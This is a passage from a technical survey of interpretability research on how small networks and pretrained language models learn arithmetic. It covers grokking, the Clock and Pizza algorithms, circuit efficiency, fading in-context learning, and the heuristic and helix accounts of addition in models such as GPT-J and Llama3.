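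Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, dispute that the ordinary transformer runs a different algorithm. The MLP neurons tuned to one frequency would together receive a point on a circle if the attention heads multiplied the inputs, and a point inside a disc if the heads only averaged them. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a disc in both kinds of transformer, including a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They also trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded which input pair each neuron responded to most. The distribution was almost the same for the two kinds of transformer. The researchers conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

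This affects only part of Nanda and colleagues' explanation of their transformer. The MLP's output still encodes the summed angle, and the dispute is only about whether the attention heads multiply the inputs before the MLP receives them. A shared disc also doesn't show that the networks are alike from then on, because the logits depend on later weights too. The gap between 0.17 and 0.85 may therefore still reflect a real difference.

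The design of the network affects the shape. In a network that keeps the two input vectors separate instead of adding them, the inputs to the neurons form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which preserves both positions in full. The disc is a flattened version of this torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat the two as members of one family, but a stricter classification could separate them.

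### What recurs across other operations

The same question arises for tasks other than addition. *A Toy Model of Universality* describes networks trained on seven groups. A group is a set of items with a rule for combining any two of them. One example is the 120 ways to reorder five objects, combined by doing one reordering after another. The networks turned each item into a matrix, multiplied the two matrices, and compared the product with the matrix of every candidate answer. The Clock algorithm is the special case of this method for modular addition, where the matrices are rotations.

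MLPs and transformers both learned this method for all seven groups, with four random starts each. But several sets of matrices work for each group, and networks differed in which sets they learned, how many, and in what order. For the reorderings of five objects, the simplest set assigns each reordering +1 or −1, depending on whether an even or odd number of swaps produces it, which rules out half the candidate answers. The network that the team studied most closely learned this set around epoch 250, and learned a set of four-by-four matrices that distinguishes all 120 reorderings around epoch 50,000. After training, deleting the later set raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, while deleting the earlier one raised it only to 0.0009. The earlier set still helped slightly, so the later gain extended the existing mechanism.

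The researchers call this weak universality, meaning that networks share the same principle but differ in its details. Their results are evidence against strong universality, in which the details would also be the same.

Even the principle is open to dispute. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) gives a different explanation of networks trained on reorderings, based on cosets, which are sets such as all the reorderings that move object 2 to position 5. On this account, each neuron detects whether the answer belongs to a certain coset and, if not, raises the logits of answers outside it. The network would then find the answer by elimination, without needing to multiply matrices.

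Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, trained 100 networks on the same reorderings and found the patterns behind both explanations in every one. They combined the two explanations into a more detailed account and tested it by writing a program that uses it to prove a minimum accuracy without trying every input. The program proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. For another 45%, it could not prove any minimum accuracy, and inspection showed that the weights departed from the account. A similar program based on cosets alone could not prove a minimum for any network. The more detailed account therefore fits only about half of the networks, although all 100 look alike under the earlier explanations.

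Wu and colleagues also repeated the coset study's interventions on a network that could not have been using the coset algorithm, and the results were in the same direction as before. Intervention results can therefore be consistent with a wrong explanation.

### One abstract algorithm for all of them

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all the known solutions to modular addition follow one template, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets one identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits the number to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second limits it to 10, 23, 36 and so on. The number must be 10, because no other number below 91 is on both lists.

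A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors, so the networks use approximate clues to the answer. On the circle with frequency 1, the neighbors of 10 are 9 and 11. On the circle with frequency 3, they are 49 and 30. If one group of neurons raises the scores of answers close to 10 on the first circle and another does the same on the second, 10 gets the highest total score. McCracken and colleagues call such a set of neighbors an approximate coset. Real neurons respond to wider ranges, and their response weakens with distance. In this template, Clock and Pizza are two ways to compute the same clues.

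The template implies that a network needs few frequencies. Let $n$ be the modulus and $m$ the number of frequencies, chosen at random. The right answer then scores $m$, one point from each frequency. McCracken and colleagues prove that it beats every wrong answer by more than $\delta m$, with probability at least $\rho$, if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

Four frequencies are enough for an even chance of a lead of at least a tenth of the score when the modulus is 113, and eight are enough when it is 11,300. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, in MLPs and in both kinds of transformer. When the researchers replaced first-layer neurons with pure waves in networks of one to four layers, the networks stayed accurate across a wide range of training settings. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, all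 the designs favored frequencies that give exact cosets.

Results from a very different design also fit the template. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) trained a network that has no attention and reads its input one token at a time. The network used six frequencies to add modulo 113, and its final state contained the cosine and sine of the summed angle. Deleting any one frequency left accuracy above 99%, but deleting four cut it to 28%, as one would expect if each frequency provides partial evidence for the answer.

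However, the template is so broad that it can hide real differences between networks. McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to use exact cosets, and widened the idea when they found that most frequencies did not provide them. In transformers with several layers, later neurons often carry waves of the summed angle, but later neurons in MLPs do not have to. McCracken and colleagues' extension of the template to all groups is also still a conjecture, and it relies partly on the coset account that Wu and colleagues found incomplete.

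### The same algorithm in more or fewer neurons

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained MLPs with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on addition modulo 31, varying the learning rule, which is the procedure that turns errors into weight changes. Under every rule that led to grokking, the network learned the same wave-based algorithm, and checks showed no sign of Pizza. Under four other rules, the networks memorized the training pairs and had not generalized after 15,000 epochs. The learning rule can therefore determine whether a network replaces its lookup at all.

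Among the networks that did generalize, the rule changed the size of the circuit. Sager and colleagues estimated the number of neurons in use from the size $a_j$ of each neuron's outgoing weights:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j a_j\right)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

This measure equals 100 if 100 neurons have equal outgoing weights and the rest have none. Under a standard rule, it was about 154. Weight decay nearly eliminated neurons that received only a weak error signal. When the researchers made the signal equally strong for every neuron, the measure rose to 254 and test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

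They could also make this change after a network had grokked. Within 300 epochs of the switch, the estimated share of neurons in use rose from 60% to over 95%, and test accuracy stayed above 98%. This is a re-implementation, since neurons that had done almost nothing took over part of the same computation.

The size of the circuit affects how many neurons can be removed and how quickly the network learns a new task. When the least important neurons were removed first, the smaller circuit could lose 62% of its neurons before accuracy fell below 90%, while the larger one could lose only 20%. The network with the smaller circuit also learned subtraction in 640 epochs, compared with 1,540 for the network with the larger circuit and 1,410 for an untrained network. Much of this advantage came from its nearly unused neurons, which were free for the new task. Knowing that both networks use the same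 algorithm would not have been enough to predict which would learn subtraction faster.

### Reusing parts for a different operation

If two tasks share an algorithm, parts learned for one might work for the other. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues tested this with arithmetic modulo 97 in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024). They took either the embedding or the attention and MLP layers from a trained network, froze them, and trained the remaining parts on another operation.

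Embeddings learned on addition sped up subtraction, and vice versa. But embeddings from addition hindered multiplication, although networks could learn it with frozen random embeddings. The attention and MLP layers from addition did speed up multiplication, and vice versa. Furuta and colleagues point out that order doesn't matter in either operation. Another reason may be that multiplication modulo a prime becomes addition if one relabels the numbers. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so adding the exponents gives 2 × 6 as $3^5$, or 5. A network that already has layers for adding would only need to learn the new labels, which belong in the embedding.

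Reusing parts of a trained network helped with some slightly harder operations. A new network needed half of all pairs to learn $2a+b$, but 30% was enough with the embedding from addition. For $ab+b$, reusing the layers from multiplication reduced the share of pairs needed by the same amount. Reuse often hurt with more complicated formulas. New networks learned $(a+b)^3$ from 30% of the pairs, but networks with frozen layers from addition never learned it.

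A failed transfer does not prove that two tasks need different algorithms. Furuta and colleagues froze layers from a subtraction network and trained a new embedding and new output weights around them, and the layers did not work even for subtraction. Frozen layers may depend on details of the embedding they were originally trained with, even when the algorithm is the same.

### Which description predicts behavior on new inputs

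A shift from Clock to Pizza is a replacement if one describes how the network combines its inputs, because it now averages them instead of multiplying them. Under the template that McCracken and colleagues propose, the algorithm is the same, because the network still uses a few frequencies to narrow down the answer. Both descriptions can be true of the same network, so the choice between them depends on what one wants to predict.

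The coarse description is usually enough to predict how a network will do on pairs it has not seen, because a network that has learned the waves well will add them correctly with either algorithm. The finer description matters when the network is damaged or has too few circles. A Pizza network then fails on pairs that are nearly opposite on the circles it has, while a Clock network's errors don't depend on the distance between the inputs. Predicting the effects of pruning or further training also requires knowing how many neurons the circuit occupies.

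These experiments can't settle which description would best predict a network's answers to sums of larger numbers. Each network has vectors only for the numbers in its table, so the only new inputs it can receive are new pairs of those numbers. Language models can receive numbers of any length, and two methods that agree on short sums may make different errors on long ones. The right description for predicting such a model's answers is the least detailed one that still distinguishes methods that make different errors on the inputs in question.

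## When a general mechanism displaces a memorized one

In modular addition, networks replace memorized answers with a general rule, but in several other tasks they learn a general method first and later replace it with memorized information. A theory of replacement has to explain both directions. The main proposals are that the outcome depends on how large the weights for each mechanism must be, which mechanism forms faster, and how much the network can store.

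### Circuit efficiency

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* starts from two pressures on a network that already gets every training example right. Larger logits lower its loss, but they usually require larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. Training minimizes the sum of the two:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}}$ is the loss on the training examples, $\alpha$ is the strength of weight decay, and $\lVert\theta\rVert$, the parameter norm, measures the overall size of the weights. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits with a small parameter norm. If a lookup and a rule both give the right answers on the training examples, training can lower the total loss by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

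A memorized lookup has to store each new training example, so it needs larger weights to produce the same logits as the dataset grows. A general rule already covers the new examples and needs no change. The two are equally efficient at the critical dataset size.

For illustration, suppose the lookup adds 1 unit of weight-decay penalty per example, while the rule adds 1,000 units regardless of the number of examples. With 300 examples, the lookup has the smaller penalty and the network keeps it. With 5,000 examples, the rule's penalty is one-fifth of the lookup's, and the rule takes over. The critical size is 1,000 examples, where the two penalties are equal. Doubling weight decay doesn't change this size because it doubles both penalties.

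The Google DeepMind team that proposed the theory tested it mainly on one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 113. They measured the parameter norm needed for memorizing in networks trained on random answers, which can only be memorized, and the norm needed for the rule in networks whose logits came almost entirely from the waves of the Clock algorithm. As the theory predicts, the norm needed for memorizing grew with the number of examples, while the norm needed for the rule stayed flat. Both norms varied considerably with the random starting weights.

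A more surprising prediction is that a network will stop using the rule if its training set shrinks below the critical size, even though the remaining examples all fit the rule. The team trained networks on the whole table, then continued training them on a small part of it. When that part was small enough, accuracy on the other pairs fell from 100% to nearly zero, which the team calls ungrokking. This happened at almost the same size regardless of the strength of weight decay.

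Near the critical size, a network might also learn a mixture of the rule and the lookup. The team trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, and at least six finished with partial generalization, including one with 83% accuracy on unseen pairs. This is weaker support, because the theory allowed for such mixtures but did not require them. In the ungrokking experiments, the ratio of the rule's contribution to the lookup's contribution to the correct logit varied smoothly over six orders of magnitude as the training set size changed. Replacement in these networks is therefore an extreme case of reweighting, and the amount of data determines how far the reweighting goes.

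The theory is incomplete, however. Networks trained from scratch on about 2,000 pairs could reach 70% accuracy on unseen pairs, while networks that had already learned the rule kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. If efficiency alone determined the outcome, a network's history would not matter. The theory also relies on weight decay, but grokking can occur without it, so the DeepMind team suspects that some other effect of training also favors efficient circuits. Finally, the theory does not explain why the rule forms more slowly than the lookup, which is necessary for the network to memorize first.

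### Competition by speed

Speed matters more in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026). In-context learning is a network's ability to pick up a pattern from its input without changing its weights. The study used sequences from Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one, according to a fixed table of probabilities. A simple weather model, for example, might give a 70% chance of rain tomorrow if it rains today and 20% if it doesn't.

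Gibson and colleagues generated $K$ random tables of transition probabilities between ten states, and trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences from them. $K$ measures the diversity of the tasks. A network can estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself, which works for any table. It can also store all $K$ tables in its weights and work out which one produced the sequence. Recognizing a familiar table takes fewer observations than estimating an unknown one, so memorizing gives better predictions on the training tables. However, it fails on new ones.

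The study identified four circuits.

| Circuit | What it measures in the sequence | How it predicts the next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | How often each state occurs | Gives common states a higher probability |
| 2-Gen | Which states follow which | Finds earlier occurrences of the current state and predicts what followed them |
| 1-Mem | How often each state occurs | Identifies a stored table and uses its probabilities |
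| 2-Mem | Which states follow which | Identifies a stored table and uses its probabilities |

2-Gen uses the same kind of two-head circuit that completes "Dursley". 2-Mem averages information about all neighboring pairs into a single vector that identifies the table. When Gibson and colleagues patched this vector from one sequence into another, the network's predictions followed the first sequence's table.

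Every network began with 1-Gen, and what it learned next depended on the number of tables, $K$. With fewer than about 94 tables, it memorized them, first through 1-Mem and then gradually through 2-Mem. With more, it jumped to 2-Gen. At 94 tables, some networks memorized the tables and others jumped to 2-Gen, though they differed only in their random starting weights.

Gibson and colleagues explain this split as a race. Suppose the network's prediction is a mixture of the predictions of two circuits, $a$ and $b$:

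$$\hat{\pi} \approx \vartheta\,\hat{\pi}_a + (1-\vartheta)\,\hat{\pi}_b$$

Training raises circuit $a$'s share $\vartheta$ if $a$ currently predicts better than circuit $b$. A larger share also means larger updates to $a$ and smaller ones to $b$. A small early lead can therefore determine which circuit dominates, even if the other would eventually have predicted better. 2-Gen takes the same time to form regardless of the number of tables, but memorizing takes longer with more tables. The two take equally long at about 94 tables.

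Two interventions support this explanation. Gibson and colleagues slowed 2-Gen by shrinking the updates to one part of it, without changing what the network computes from given weights, and the threshold roughly doubled. They also sped up memorization by telling the network which table each sequence came from, and the threshold rose about tenfold. The first intervention is the cleaner test because it changes only the speed of learning, while telling the network the table also removes part of the work of memorizing.

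A network that learns 2-Gen first, because it is faster to learn, may still replace it with 2-Mem if it has the capacity to memorize the tables. Networks trained on somewhat more than 94 tables did this. The replacement took longer as $K$ grew, and Gibson and colleagues extrapolate that it would never happen above about 7,000 tables, because the network could not store and retrieve that many. A separate estimate, based on the fraction of tables that networks memorized, puts the limit at about 5,000. In a simplified model of the memorizing circuit, removing one hidden layer from the part that turns the vector into predictions reduced the limit by a factor of ten.

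### In-context learning that fades

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, had already found a general mechanism that gives way to memorization. They showed transformers eight labeled images of handwritten characters, then a ninth to label. A transformer could find the same character among the eight and copy its label. It could also memorize the labels, because each character kept the same one throughout training.

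The researchers tested which method a network used by assigning labels at random, which made memorized labels useless. Accuracy on this test rose and then fell, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study found no decline on the same kind of data, but it stopped at 500,000 steps, before the peak. Deeper networks did not retain in-context learning more reliably, but a penalty on large weights seemed to preserve it. The DeepMind team suggests that circuit efficiency explains this effect too, since copying from the context is the more general method and the penalty should favor it.

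The memorized method can also reuse parts of the general one. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that two-layer networks trained on a version of the task ended up using a hybrid of the two methods. These networks have memorized which label belongs to each character, but they still look for that label in the context and copy it. The second-layer heads do the copying both before and after the switch to the hybrid, while the first-layer heads change from attending to the previous token to attending to their own. When Singh and colleagues put the final second-layer weights into earlier checkpoints, the networks' answers hardly changed.

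These shared parts also help explain why in-context learning appears at all. Networks learned it slowly from data that required it, but quickly when the researchers gave them the finished second layer of a network that had ended with the hybrid. The two methods therefore compete over the first layer but help each other in the second. In the Markov-chain networks, the first layer keeps its role, since it attends to the previous state in both 2-Gen and 2-Mem. In both studies, a new mechanism displaces an old one but keeps some of its parts.

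In Singh and colleagues' original task, the matching image in the context was a different drawing of the same character, which makes matching harder. When they used the identical image instead, in-context learning persisted in both the small network and a 12-layer one.

The direction of the change varies with the task. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) reports the same decline on handwritten characters. But on a function-approximation task, networks relied on their weights at first and later switched to the context, particularly when it was reliable.

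*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory in which a gate selects either the context or memory, whichever predicts better. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) summarizes such an account, in which using the context is at first more accurate for rare classes, but memory becomes more accurate once the network has seen enough examples of a class. If this carries over to language models, a model could answer from memory about common subjects while still relying on the context for rare ones.

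### Memorization built on the rule

In all these cases, the memorized and general mechanisms compete for the same answers. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found a case in which memorization depends on the general mechanism. They trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of which had false answers. Every digit of a false answer was wrong, so the network could produce it only by memorizing it.

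The network learned to add before it memorized the false answers. Du and colleagues tracked the first digit of each answer. By step 4,000, the network gave the correct first digit for nearly all of the false examples, although it had never seen their correct sums. After about step 5,000, it began to give the false answers instead. By the end of training, it gave nearly all of the false answers and still added unseen numbers almost perfectly.

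The network also kept computing the correct sums. Du and colleagues applied the output weights to the vector after each layer, which shows what the network would answer if it stopped there. On the false examples, the vector after layer 2 gave the correct digit about 50% of the time and the memorized one about 10%. After layer 3, the correct digit had almost disappeared and the memorized digit appeared nearly every time.

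The correct sum might be an unused leftover, so the researchers also intervened on a network trained on a different task, answering questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To work out the answer, the network must first identify Adam's mentor, Drew. Removing the information about the mentor lowered the probability of both correct answers and memorized false ones. The drop was smaller for the memorized answers but still substantial, even though recalling them shouldn't require identifying the mentor.

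The circuits for correct and memorized answers overlapped substantially on both tasks, and the circuit for correct answers was often contained within the circuit for memorized ones. In the addition network, much of the memorization came from small changes to existing neurons. For example, the network had memorized the wrong answer 6108 for 3536 + 4028. The output of the most influential neuron for this answer fell from 2.07 to 0.18 on those inputs after memorization, but its overall pattern of responses to other sums stayed much the same. Restoring the neurons' earlier outputs sharply weakened the memorized answers and left correct addition intact.

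This is an extension, since the adding mechanism contributes even to the false answers. It doesn't refute the theories of competition, though, because the false answers were rare exceptions that no rule could cover. The network could also already add when it began to memorize them, while a network that memorizes first has no rule to build on.

### What the theories predict at larger scale

These experiments suggest that whether a general mechanism displaces a memorized one depends largely on whether it fits the training data as well. In modular addition, both can give every training answer, so the penalty on large weights can determine which one the network ends up using. In the Markov-chain task, memorizing predicts the training sequences better, so the network eventually memorizes them if it has enough capacity and training time. When some labels are false, the general rule fits most examples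 and the network memorizes the rest.

Extended to language models, the theories have different implications.

| | More training data | More parameters | One pass over a large corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit efficiency | Lookups become more expensive, so rules take over where they exist | No clear prediction, because size could change both costs | Rules should win, if training lasts long enough for the cheaper mechanism to take over |
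| Competition by speed, with limited capacity | More varied data slows memorization, so general mechanisms form first | The network can memorize more, so a general mechanism may fade after long training | Training may end before memorization catches up |
| Memorization built on the rule | More exceptions are added to the same rule | The network can store more exceptions and keep the rule | The network learns few exceptions, because each takes many repetitions |

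Single-pass training should favor general mechanisms under all three accounts. In the addition experiment by Du and colleagues, for example, memorization of the false answers began only after about 250 passes through the data. The accounts differ most in their predictions for a larger model trained for a long time. Under the capacity account, this model could lose a general mechanism that a smaller model would keep. If memorization builds on the general mechanism, the larger model keeps it and adds more exceptions. Disabling the general mechanism late in training would distinguish these two accounts, because the memorized answers would be harmed only if they depend on it.

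Little direct evidence exists on how model size affects whether a general mechanism displaces a memorized one. *Too Big to Think* (2025) describes a model with 10.63 million parameters trained on small additions and subtractions for 1.5 million iterations. The model got about 98% of familiar problems right but none of the 40 held-out problems that combined 5 and 7. The paper suggests that high-capacity models can continue to rely on memorization, but one model isn't enough to show that size was the cause.

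*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses measured times for memorizing and generalizing to predict the model size at which grokking begins. As the modulus grew, the range of sizes that reliably grokked narrowed, as predicted. At moduli of 193, 197 and 199, no size tested showed delayed generalization in all ten random starts. Grokking may therefore require a closer match between model size and task than large models usually have.

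### Grokking-like transitions in language-model pretraining

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Li and colleagues report that the loss on groups of training texts leveled off well before accuracy rose on related test questions, and that the timing varied between groups. After the loss leveled off, related texts also began to use more similar sequences of experts.

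The evidence for replacement here is weak. Li and colleagues count a text as memorized when its loss is low and stable, but they acknowledge that this can happen before the model has seen the text, in which case the low loss may reflect generalization from similar texts. They also focused on test questions that the model answered consistently by the end, so accuracy on those questions was bound to rise at some point. More similar routing suggests the texts share more computation, but without an intervention it can't show that an older mechanism stopped contributing.

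Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that OLMoE was tested after additional fine-tuning, which may have affected the results, and that the study had no held-out set comparable to its training texts. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters and tested whether each preferred a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. They split the test pairs by whether the relevant phrase had appeared word for word in the training text.

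For five kinds of grammatical construction, the models generally reached 80% accuracy on phrases that appear in the training text earlier than on other phrases. Random divisions of the test pairs rarely produced such a large delay. However, phrases in the training text probably contain more common words, and random divisions don't control for that. The delay is consistent with a grammatical rule replacing memorized phrases, but also with a single mechanism that learns common cases first.

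Both studies describe a transition in one direction, but Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found repeated reversals in OLMo3 and Apertus, two families of open models. In one test, the prompt contains three addition and subtraction problems whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model that continues the pattern answers 4, and one that does the arithmetic answers 8. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 scored 81% on this test after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

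Accuracy on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable throughout, so the model had not become worse overall. A single further training step hardly changed the behavior, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. Larger models generalized more often on the same tests but showed similar swings on harder ones. Wen and colleagues propose that general and shallow circuits compete for limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of training determines which dominates.

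They measured behavior and did not trace the circuits, so this explanation is still a conjecture. But the model recovered its accuracy within 20 billion tokens, less than 1% of what it had already trained on. The arithmetic mechanism seems more likely to have lost influence for a while than to have been destroyed and rebuilt, which would make the change a reweighting. None of the theories from small networks predicts such frequent reversals. Ungrokking comes closest, but it followed a drastic cut in the training data, while OLMo3 trained on randomly shuffled text throughout.

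The swings can affect what a model learns later. Wen and colleagues gave the same further training in mathematics to two OLMo3 checkpoints, one taken after 4.5 trillion training tokens that did well on their tests, and one taken after 4.9 trillion that did badly. The earlier checkpoint then scored 36.3% on a set of difficult science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%.

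## How pretrained language models add two numbers

Pretrained language models learn to add as a by-product of predicting text. Some researchers studying their internals report thousands of simple pattern rules, others report numbers represented as points on circles, as in the modular addition networks, and others report separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds. If these are different mechanisms, a model could replace one with another as it improves. But they could also be one mechanism described at different levels of detail, in which case some apparent replacements would only be changes in how researchers describe it.

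### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four models with no extra training in arithmetic: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. Each prompt contained two numbers from 0 to 300 and one of the four basic operators, as in "226 − 68 =". Every answer was a single token, so the models had to produce it in one forward pass.

The researchers used activation patching to find which parts of the models mattered, and described Llama3-8B in the most detail. It needed only six attention heads each for addition, subtraction and division, and 20 for multiplication. Three heads were used for all four operators. They copied the first number, the operator and the second number to the position of the equals sign, where MLPs in the second half of the model computed the answer.

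Nikankin and colleagues measured the faithfulness of this circuit $c$ as

$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M) - NL(\emptyset)}$$

$NL$ is the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit of any token. $M$ is the whole model, and $\emptyset$ is the model with every part set to its average value. The circuit averaged 0.96 across the four operators, which means the right answer's logit stayed close to the highest logit. It doesn't mean the circuit answered 96% of problems correctly.

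In each of the later MLPs, about 200 neurons, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. That makes 3,200 neurons per operator across 16 layers. Plots of how strongly each neuron responded to every pair of numbers show patterns that a person can name. Some neurons respond when a number or the result falls in a certain range, has certain digits or leaves a certain remainder. Others respond when the two numbers are equal.

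For 226 − 68, one neuron in layer 24 responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range, including the right answer, 158, but also 151 and 179. Suppose a second neuron raises the logits of numbers that end in 8, and a third raises the logits of numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Within the range, 158, 168 and 178 end in 8, but only 158 leaves a remainder of 2. All three neurons raise the logit of 158, and no more than two raise the logit of any other number. The real model adds up the effects of many more neurons, which differ in strength. Some neurons respond to only one of the two input numbers, such as an even first number, and often pass that information to later layers instead of raising the logits of possible answers.

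Nikankin and colleagues counted a neuron as carrying out a heuristic if at least 60% of the prompts on which the neuron had its strongest effect fit that heuristic. By this standard, 91% of the important neurons carried out at least one. The researchers chose the categories by looking at the plots, and they acknowledge that this may impose human concepts on the model.

They then ran two knockout experiments. In the first, they disabled all the neurons for one heuristic and tested the model on 100 problems that fit it and 100 that did not. Accuracy on the fitting problems fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and it fell less on the others. In the second, they took a problem, found all the heuristics that fit it, and disabled the strongest neurons from those heuristics. This lowered accuracy far more than disabling equally many neurons from heuristics that did not fit.

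The knockouts show that the neurons contribute to the answers and that their effects are selective, but not that the heuristics are unrelated, as the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests. A well-organized algorithm could also consist of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, and knocking out some of them would cause the same selective failures.

In Llama3-70B, too, a small share of neurons supplied the answers, and targeted knockouts did the most damage. The model got 99% of multiplications right, compared with 84% for Llama3-8B, but Nikankin and colleagues did not find a different kind of mechanism in it. The knockouts had a stronger effect than in Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The researchers suggest that Llama3-70B's size and more modern training gave it a better-developed set of heuristics.

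### The heuristics during training

Nikankin and colleagues also asked whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism. They examined Pythia-6.9B every 10,000 steps from step 23,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. The share of the final model's heuristic neurons already present rose gradually. At each checkpoint, most of the heuristics' contribution to the answers, 79% on average, came from heuristics also found in the final model. The rest came from heuristics that later faded.

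At every checkpoint, disabling the 25 neurons per layer whose heuristics fit the problem cut accuracy to nearly zero on problems the model had answered correctly. If a separate mechanism could answer these problems alone, accuracy should have stayed higher. The researchers conclude that the heuristics developed steadily and did not replace anything. If so, most of the improvement over this period extended what the model had already learned, since it kept using the early heuristics while adding others.

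However, the analysis of Pythia started at step 23,000 because that was the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic performance. It covers about the last five-sixths of training and leaves out the period when the skill first appeared. During that period, Pythia could have memorized some sums and then replaced the memorized answers with heuristics, as the small networks replaced theirs with a rule.

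Pythia-6.9B is also a weak example of a model that can add, because at the end of training it got only 30% of these additions and 4% of the subtractions right. Its 75% on division overstates its ability, since half of the division problems have 0 as their answer. The checkpoint study therefore shows continuity in a model that remained poor at arithmetic. The mechanism might have changed later in a model that went on to master addition.

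### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. With smaller numbers and added instructions in the prompt, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

They began with how the models represent single numbers. In GPT-J, the vectors for numbers contained strong waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, along with a part that grows steadily with the number. Combining a circle with a straight line gives a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. Kantamneni and Tegmark used four circles that share one line:

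$$h_a \approx C\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top}$$

Here $h_a$ is the model's vector for the number $a$, the periods $T_1$ to $T_4$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and $C$ is a table of fitted weights that places the nine values in the model's much larger vector. The sum 36 + 59 then becomes four modular additions:

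| Period of the circle | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

As in the small networks, each circle rules out wrong answers that another circle places close to the right answer. On the largest circle, 94 and 96 are 3.6 degrees from 95, but on the smallest they are on the opposite side from it. The largest circle in turn separates 95 from the other numbers ending in 5.

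According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J adds in four steps, which they regard as a form of the Clock algorithm from the small modular addition networks:

1. The model represents each number as a helix at that number's own position in the text.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum.
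4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 and a few attention heads read that helix and raise the logit of the answer.

To test the first step, they used activation patching on GPT-J, but copied in the fitted helix for a number instead of its saved vector. If the helix contains what the model uses, it should raise the logit of the right answer for that number. They compared it with the full original vector and with a general-purpose summary that keeps the nine directions along which the vectors vary most. They repeated the test on five other tasks:

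| Task for a number $a$ | Rise with the full vector | Rise with the summary | Rise with the helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| Remainder of $a$ divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

The helix did better than the summary on addition, subtraction and the remainder task, but worse on division, multiplication and the simple equation. The models probably use other information about numbers for the last three tasks. The evidence for the helix is stronger for addition, where removing the helix from a number's vector hurt performance about as much as removing the whole vector, and a helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no useful effect.

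For the later steps, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a helix for the sum closely matched the vector at the last position. They also replaced the inputs to the most important 1% of GPT-J's neurons with values calculated from the helices. The calculated values gave about 75% of the performance of the real inputs.

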